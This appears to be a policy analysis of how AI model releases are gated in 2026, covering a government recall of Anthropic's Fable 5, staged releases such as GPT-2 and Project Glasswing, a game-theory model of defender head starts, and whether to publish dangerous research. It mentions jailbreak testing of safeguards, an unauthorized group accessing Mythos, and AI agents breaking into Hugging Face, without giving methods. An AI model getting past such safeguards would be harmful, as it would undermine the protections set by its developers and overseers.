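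Secrecy gives large companies an advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies also have the resources to negotiate. Anthropic sent a co-founder and several senior engineers to Washington, where the company held scores of meetings with the administration and a long list of agencies. A developer with 20 employees could not do that while its only product was offline, and might never release a model that risked being taken offline.

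Access to officials also mattered because the recall began with a warning from Amazon's chief executive, who already had a call with the White House. The warning was fairly credible, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it. Nobody has named the five or more other companies that called. If officials respond to private calls without publishing the evidence, a company could use such a call to delay a rival's model, although there is no evidence that one did so here.

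The most serious worry about this gatekeeper is that its power could be used politically. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. After the recall, an official told Axios, "They screwed us." A person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might simply be a better attitude from Anthropic, but a developer's attitude should not matter when a gatekeeper is judging a model's safety.

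There is also evidence against a political motive. The administration called the recall a national security measure unrelated to its other disputes with the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Bessent had previously helped repair relations with Anthropic. OpenAI also faced a restriction, nine days after its chief executive sat next to Trump at an international summit on June 17. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline while OpenAI got a request, possibly because Anthropic's model was already public.

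Nobody outside the government can determine the motive for the recall, which is itself a weakness of the system. The Center for American Progress accepts that the recall may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but if they happened, the public would have no reliable way to find out, because it cannot see the criteria or the list of partners.

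### What a block leaves unknown

No one can observe the harm that the recall may have prevented. Anthropic said that it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, but the old version of Fable 5 was public for only three days. If leaving it online for another 19 days would have carried a 10 percent chance of a serious attack, then at the same rate the chance in the first three days was less than 2 percent. No attack would be likely in that time even if the danger was real. The months since July also reveal little about the old version's risk, because Fable 5 came back with different safeguards.

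To defend the recall, someone has to believe that the harm it was likely to prevent outweighed the public's loss of Fable 5 for 19 days. If there was a 1 percent chance that the shutdown prevented a serious attack, it was justified only if that attack would have done more harm than the model does good in about five years. If the chance was 10 percent, the attack would only have to outweigh about six months of benefit. A successful attack on a national banking system might meet either threshold, while a theft from one company would probably meet neither. This estimate leaves out the harm of making every later release less predictable, and any benefit from making developers more careful.

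The government could reduce the uncertainty without revealing attack methods. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the recall, so it could publish how often each set failed and whether any failure gave an attacker more help than a weaker model would. The recall would look much more reasonable if the old safeguards failed badly in tests that Anthropic never saw. If the two sets performed about equally well, the country went without the model for 19 days for very little benefit.

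## Releasing in stages, and what others can release meanwhile

The Fable 5 recall took a model away from everyone at once. A developer can avoid such all-or-nothing decisions by releasing in stages. It first releases a weaker version or gives access to a few users, then uses the results to decide whether to go further. Each decision is smaller than a full release and better informed than the last.

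### What a trial stage is worth

Consider again a release whose possible loss is nine times its possible gain, which a gatekeeper should allow only if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. Suppose the developer first opens the model to customers who make up 5 percent of its eventual use. If the model is dangerous, 5 percent of the harm happens during this trial, but nine times out of ten the trial reveals the danger and the developer stops. The expected loss from a dangerous model falls from 9 times the gain to

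0.05 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 9 ≈ 1.3 times the gain,

so the gatekeeper could accept a chance of harm of up to 43 percent. If the trial reveals the danger only half the time, the limit drops to 17 percent.

The choice of early users therefore matters a great deal. A bank's security team will find out how well a model repairs software, but it won't try to use the model to steal from another bank. If trusted users report no problems, that is weak evidence about what criminals would do, so a developer also needs people who try to misuse the model.

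The calculation fails if the first stage includes the weights. One user can copy them for everyone else, so a 5 percent release becomes a full one and the limit goes back to 10 percent. A developer that wants to publish weights can still start with a smaller model and withhold the larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

The developer also has to be willing to stop the release if the results of a stage are bad enough. Otherwise, the stages only delay the launch.

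### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had trained four versions and held back the larger ones, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

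| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI learned by watching how people used the smaller versions and by giving research partners early access to the larger ones. It learned more from the partners, because they could test the withheld model directly instead of guessing from a weaker one.

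Researchers at Cornell University picked the best three or four of every 20 news stories GPT-2 wrote and asked people to rate their credibility. Readers found the stories credible about 66 percent of the time when they came from the 355-million-parameter version and around 75 percent of the time when they came from the two larger versions, about the same as for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two larger versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for OpenAI's November decision because it suggested that the last step would add less risk than the August one.

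Other results were less reassuring. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that the copies picked up each ideology fairly quickly. OpenAI's simple detector classified 88 percent of texts correctly for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74 percent for the largest, and guessing would score 50 percent. The stronger detector reached about 95 percent.

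Even 95 percent accuracy is less useful than it sounds. Suppose GPT-2 wrote one in every 100 comments on a website, and the detector was wrong about 5 percent of both human and machine comments. Only 16 percent of the comments it flagged would be GPT-2's, so a site that deleted them all would mostly be deleting comments written by people.

OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing the code for it, and they seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admit that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so the monitoring was good evidence about amateurs but not about the groups with the most resources.

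It is unclear what would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the next version. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that misuse in the wild would affect the timing of releases, but they did not say how much misuse would be too much. They also found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for better ways to do so. OpenAI eventually released every version, so the case shows what a developer can learn from releasing in stages, but it does not show a stage serving its main purpose of stopping the next release when needed.

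The partners' independence had limits too. OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to send the company any paper 30 days before submitting it and to get approval before publishing, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. METR accepted a broadly similar condition for its GPT-5 review six years later.

### The students who copied it

By the summer of 2019, OpenAI no longer had sole control over whether the public got a model like the largest GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy and intended to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and explained why in June. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University also built a copy and published it in August, partly to show that others could build one.

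This is a small natural test of many independent gatekeepers. OpenAI and Leahy both held back their models, but the public got a similar one anyway because a third group released it. Leahy's restraint delayed public access by about two months at most. This result matches what the unilateralist's curse would predict, although three groups are far too few to measure how strong the curse is.

Leahy's change of mind is more encouraging. One remedy for the curse is for people to share their reasons before acting, and this seems to have worked on the one person known to have reconsidered. But it could not work on people OpenAI didn't know about. Before the announcement, the company was unsure whether or how soon other laboratories would build similar models, and afterwards it largely could not find out how far the copying efforts had got. A developer that doesn't know what others are building cannot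 tell how much its own decision matters.

Other organizations made their own release decisions during the same months. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes news articles, in steps. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, while Salesforce released a large text generator called CTRL with an analysis of its social effects. Caution spread quite widely without any authority requiring it, but one confident group was enough to make the others' caution largely irrelevant.

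Nobody seems to have shown that the Brown copy did serious harm. It may well have been a good release, and its creators may have judged the danger better than OpenAI did. But if GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared in February, the same decisions would still have led to its release.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic staged a release by choosing who got access first, rather than by releasing smaller models first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It expected models with similar hacking abilities to spread soon and wanted the makers of important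 software to fix flaws first.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. The May 22 update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

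Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It published more detail about these.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and serious among those checked | 1,094 |
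| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked, at the maintainers' request) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: maintainers normally get 90 days, its count probably missed some patches released without an announcement, and the people who write patches had too much work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7.

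Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic expects outsiders to trust figures they can't check. It also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about secrecy is partly fair. Anthropic can't describe an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, but it published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, so once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that it had them in April. The dispute about ability is harder to settle. Mozilla's comparison involved two different versions of Firefox, and Anthropic said that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. There is stronger evidence that Mythos was unusual in its ability to carry out attacks, which AISI measured independently.

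If weaker models could already find many of the same flaws, giving defenders early access to Mythos and keeping it from attackers both mattered less than they seemed to. The main problem would then have been the shortage of people to write patches, with or without Glasswing.

Each extra partner also made a leak more likely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but still had access two weeks later. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

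If each organization had an independent 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. Counting only the partners would understate the risk, since the reported leak came through a contractor. Letting an outsider in does less damage than leaking the weights, because the developer can cut off intruders once it finds them.

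### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic picked the first partners, but the government's influence grew when the company wanted to add more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites a Bloomberg report that the administration objected to expanding access to roughly 120 organizations because of security concerns and limited computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

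In June the company went further than the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The new members, which included power, water and healthcare organizations, had to meet security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.

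Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect makes sense, because a repair to widely used software protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. This approach does less for a small hospital whose old equipment runs software that nobody else uses. A company that sells AI to some of its partners also has commercial reasons to favor particular ones. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

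### One model, two sets of safeguards

In the next stage, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, separating the model's general usefulness from its hacking ability. Fable 5's classifiers passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Most users therefore lost little, but biologists lost most of the new model's value in their field until Anthropic could open a separate program for them.

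This arrangement lets a developer set a different threshold for each kind of user. Giving a security engineer a working attack on her own company's server has a large benefit and a small risk, whereas giving the same attack to an anonymous account might have a small benefit and a large risk. But the public version still contains all of the dangerous abilities, so its safety depends on safeguards that someone may get past. The small version of GPT-2 did not have the large version's abilities in its weights, so no prompt could have brought them out.

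Anthropic had made the general release depend on having strong enough safeguards, but it never published a numerical threshold for "strong enough". On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5. The engineers' work may have been further along than the June 2 statement indicated. Still, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the launch, and outsiders had no published standard for judging whether that should have delayed the release.

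Later stages gave more people the results of the model's work without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that from August 21, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, list its flaws and suggest patches, but could not ask it to write an attack. This is much safer than open access, though a list of flaws would also help an attacker who managed to scan someone else's software. On October 6, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider program with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

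### How long should defenders have a head start?

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical game to work out how long defenders should have a new model before a laboratory releases it to everyone. The laboratory first announces the length of this head start. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws, each playing as well as possible given the head start.

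Each round of the game is one week. To stop an attack, the defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Once the patch is released, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw. Each player can try one step per round, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

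Every week that the attacker uses a working exploit, it does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch. The laboratory wants to keep that damage low but also pays for waiting. If *W* is the number of weeks in the head start and *c* the weekly cost of delay, it chooses *W* to maximize

defender's welfare − *c* × *W*.

A head start of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

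The main result is easier to see in terms of how long each side takes. If a step succeeds with probability *k* each week, it takes 1/*k* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker's weekly chance of building an exploit is 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with Mythos Preview, so the average time for that step falls from about seven weeks to four. Their estimates give these average totals for all the steps for a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from a published patch.

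| Who has Mythos Preview (everyone else has Opus 4.6) | Weeks until a patch goes out | Weeks until an exploit is ready | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 | 11.7 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 | 11.7 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the attacker more than the defender. In the full game, when both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged. The defender benefits when its model is better than the attacker's. A head start for the defender creates that gap, while a public release or a complete block leaves both sides with the same model.

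For Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raised the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Assuming the laboratory lost 0.05 for each week of delay, it lost 1.2 in total, so waiting was worthwhile.

The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days specifically. With one flaw instead of two, the best length falls to 84 days. No public data show what delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked 0.05 from the part of the range where the choice of length is not trivial. They also say that their conversion from rounds to days is approximate.

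Landolt and colleagues took the success rates from GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each "expert" read test results and estimated how often each step would succeed. When they varied the rates by as much as the five disagreed, a head start was still best in 80 to 95 percent of trials. But Li and Hai's experiment showed that repeated answers from one model tend to share errors, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the panel's disagreement, and those percentages look too high.

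Some of the game's simplifications favor the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. No real company can do this. All defenders also get the new model at the same time, whereas Glasswing began with about 50 organizations. The game includes at most three software flaws, so its defender never faces thousands of reports with too few people to handle them. Landolt and colleagues found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome most, and Glasswing's results suggest that real defenders were weakest at this. A head start that produces only a long list of unpatched flaws would help much less than the game predicts.

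Another simplification exaggerates the harm, because the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores any downside to itself. The game also leaves out safeguards, such as the classifiers that blocked Fable 5's hacking ability when it reached the public 63 days after the Glasswing announcement. Attackers who couldn't get past those classifiers were still waiting for an equally capable model after its release.

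The game's most important omission is competition. In the game, the attacker gets the new model only when the laboratory releases it. But if a rival publishes an equally capable model in week 10, a planned 24-week head start ends that week, even if the first laboratory keeps its promise.

### How soon others catch up

How long any head start lasts therefore depends on how far behind other developers are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this in July 2026. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by then, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

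AISI had fewer long simulations than short tasks, so it put less weight on the seven-month figure. It also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try special techniques to improve their results. However, it had compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the large jump in April, and nobody could yet say whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

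*Open-weight models*, by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate. It found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index, so this is not evidence that the gap widened after July. The average lag in general ability in 2026 was shorter, at four months by Epoch AI's measure.

| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
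|---|---|
| Hacking, open models of early to mid-2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |

The lag between closed and open models limits what any gatekeeper can achieve by blocking one company. If a government permanently blocked a closed model and open models caught up after five months, attackers would be delayed only by those five months, even though the public would never regain access to the closed model. The open models would also be more dangerous in attackers' hands. CAISI found, for example, that the safeguards on the open model GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits.

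A model's price matters as well as its ability. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A national gate is also limited because the developers closing the gap are often in another country. When Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI could warn people but could not stop the release. Even within the United States, the American review reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

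China could set up its own gate for Chinese models. But its draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so they would not affect models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. China would therefore have to apply the rules to a dangerous model before its developer published it.

### What a delay can buy

Blocking a release can still be useful even if others will catch up. AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare for everyone having similar abilities. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast the defenders work.

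"The Oracle's Gambit" estimates that with Mythos Preview, a defender takes about ten weeks on average to find a flaw and send out a patch, and users take about nine more to install it everywhere. The total is roughly four and a half months. A lag of seven months would be more than long enough, but a lag of four months would end before everybody had installed the average patch. Small changes in the lag matter a lot in this range, so it would be worth delaying a dangerous open release by even a month or two.

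The same calculation shows why a gatekeeper should be careful about whom it delays. The review under Executive Order 14409 comes before trusted partners get the model. If the lag is four to seven months, a full 30-day review takes up a seventh to a quarter of the time those partners have to prepare. The review may still be worth it, since it could prevent a model from reaching the wrong partner. But a delay lengthens the defenders' head start only if they can use the model while the public waits. The recall of Mythos 5 shortened that head start because it took the model away from the Glasswing partners too.

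Delaying a release is more valuable if rivals learn from the leader's released models. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Holding a model back slows rivals and increases their lag if they depend heavily on distillation, but not if they depend mostly on their own research. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributes to rivals' progress, though this affects how much blocking a release can achieve.

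Supporters of open models argue that open release helps defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Equal access favors the attacker in the game, which supports Papadatos on speed. But Delangue is right that defenders left out of early access programs may have no way to get a capable model except through open release, and most hospitals are in that position.

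A delay is also more valuable if the preparations made during it last. A patch keeps working after attackers get a better model, although that model may find new flaws. The nine months that OpenAI gained with GPT-2 gave less lasting protection, because better writing models could make the detectors obsolete. Solaiman and colleagues expected this, and hoped that the public would use the time to become more skeptical of what it read. A delay of a few months is therefore easier to justify for a model that finds software flaws, if someone is fixing them, than for one whose main danger is persuasive text.

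## Deciding whether to publish dangerous research

Laboratories also have to decide whether to publish what their models and scientists discover. In 2011 two teams of virologists had to decide whether to explain how they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice about weaknesses they had found in the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models.

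### Why a secret is harder to review than a model

A published result cannot be recalled, unlike a hosted model, and it may fit on a few pages. Researchers can still choose to release only part of it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. For example, a virologist could publish a conclusion without the method, and a cryptographer could warn a product's makers about a flaw months before publishing it.

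Merely learning that something is possible can help a rival. A team that knows a cipher has a weakness will search longer before giving up, and an AI laboratory can put more computing power into the search. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the leading laboratories told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign laboratory with plenty of computers could find that information useful without seeing any of the mathematics.

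Reviewing dangerous research also carries a bigger security risk than testing a model. A tester can attack a hosted model without having its weights, but a reviewer usually has to learn a secret result to judge it. Each extra reviewer is one more person who might talk, lose a laptop or get hacked.

Suppose a panel of *n* reviewers decides by majority whether to publish a dangerous result. Let *w* be the chance that the panel wrongly approves it and *e* the chance that any one reviewer leaks it. The result gets out with probability

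1 − (1 − *w*) × (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The table uses the reviewers from earlier examples, who each approve something dangerous 20 percent of the time and make their errors independently.

| Reviewers | Gets out if nobody leaks | If each leaks with probability 1% | If each leaks with probability 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
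| 7 | 0.033 | 0.099 | 0.219 |
| 21 | 0.001 | 0.191 | 0.473 |

The best panel size is seven reviewers if each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the result, and three if the chance is 3 percent. A panel of 21 would almost never approve the result by mistake, but with a 3 percent chance each, at least one reviewer would leak it nearly half the time.

Shared errors make large panels even less attractive, because an extra reviewer who thinks like the others adds little accuracy but as much risk of a leak as an independent one. If the reviewers share one judgement half the time, the best panel at the 1 percent leak rate has five members, and the result still gets out 17 percent of the time. At the 3 percent rate, a single reviewer does slightly better than any panel.

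These figures leave out wrongful blocks, which a larger panel also reduces, so a larger panel may be worth the added exposure when a result is valuable. They also assume that nobody else knows the secret. If 30 colleagues and journal referees already know it and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 26 percent before the review starts, and seven reviewers raise it only to 31 percent. Extra reviewers add the most risk when a discovery is new and only a few people know about it.

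### The bird flu papers

By 2011, health authorities knew of nearly 600 people who had been infected with the H5N1 bird flu virus, and about 60 percent of them had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people.

Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam gave the H5N1 bird flu virus a few mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between cages. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic virus, and this hybrid also spread between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

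The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never recommended this for any paper before. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. Fouchier had already described his main finding at a conference in Malta that September, so only the details could still be kept secret.

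In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to Geneva to discuss the papers. Most were influenza researchers or public health officials. The group favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Participants thought the details would help health workers recognize dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and they saw no practical way to share those details with only some scientists.

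The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier also needed an export license from the Dutch government, which could have stopped his paper even after the American board changed its mind.

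Many of the board members who had wanted to withhold the details must have changed their minds, because the board was largely the same in March as it had been in the autumn. The NIH did not replace 11 of the board's longest-serving members until 2014.

The board had new information when it voted in March. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, whereas news reports had suggested a much deadlier virus. Members also heard more about the benefits for monitoring wild viruses and received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse. The practical options had changed too, because export controls and freedom of information law made it hard to share the details only with selected scientists. The choice was now closer to publishing everything or giving the details to nobody, so a member could change their vote without thinking the virus was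 any safer.

The board was also under pressure, because the WHO meeting had publicly reached the opposite conclusion and the NIH, which ran the board, had funded the research. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the March meeting's agenda and choice of speakers had favored publication.

The difference between the two votes suggests that the evidence mattered. The same members faced much the same pressure over both papers on the same days, yet a third of them opposed the one about the more worrying virus. But if pressure moved just three of the 12 members who supported Fouchier's paper, the vote would have been a tie without it. The choice of experts probably mattered too, because influenza researchers can most easily see the scientific value of the details and have the most to lose if journals start censoring their field.

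Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to cause harm. That is some evidence that publishing was the right decision, but a small chance of a pandemic could have justified withholding the details even if no pandemic followed.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Its replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different problems, which in many of the leading replacements involve lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately sent a collection of results about lattices to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It published the results on November 30.

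CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. The main result is a quantum attack on some problems involving "structured" lattices, which have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps for a problem of size *n* grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*. When *n* is 1,024, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method whose step count doubles each time *n* rises by one.

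This is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula describes what happens as *n* grows, while the American standards keep *n* at 256 and add more components for more security. CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of those standards. Older attacks need much less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform.

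Publishing was therefore a fairly easy decision. Attackers would gain nothing usable, while defenders would learn that structured lattices may be weaker than they had thought. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and standardizing systems based on a wider range of mathematics. It expected others to improve the attack, which is a reason to start that work early. Blocking publication would also have withheld Anthropic's other findings, which supported the security of unstructured lattices.

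The panel could judge the papers well, but news of its review leaked before it gave a verdict. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the panel's unpublished statement on the weekend before publication. People began to speculate that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that is not based on lattices. By Monday morning, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim.

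Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote that day that he had a copy of the result and that it did not concern RSA. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he declined to reveal more until Anthropic published. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague posts by Anthropic employees and other researchers who said they had seen the findings. A smaller review panel would have prevented only some of these leaks, because the discoverer's own staff can leak as easily as reviewers can.

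The rumors did little lasting damage because the truth was milder and came out within days. If the result had been truly dangerous, other laboratories would have learned from the same hints where to look. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15 percent on the Monday, according to *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026), so someone who knew about an announcement in advance could also have made money from a rumor without revealing any mathematics, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

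### The weaknesses nobody has described

Two days later, on December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA, in a separate notice of its own that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. Outsiders could not judge how serious it was, because neither notice specified which encryption was affected.

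Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

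| Result | Who judged it before publication | What the public got | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu that spreads between ferrets | An American advisory board, a WHO meeting and the Dutch government | Both papers in full | Watch for the mutations and prepare vaccines |
| Attack on structured lattices | Several members of an outside panel | The papers in full | Use larger safety margins and more varied designs |
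| Weaknesses in current encryption | The companies and the government | A warning that names no algorithm | Move to post-quantum encryption |

The NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request came weeks before the rumors about RSA. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

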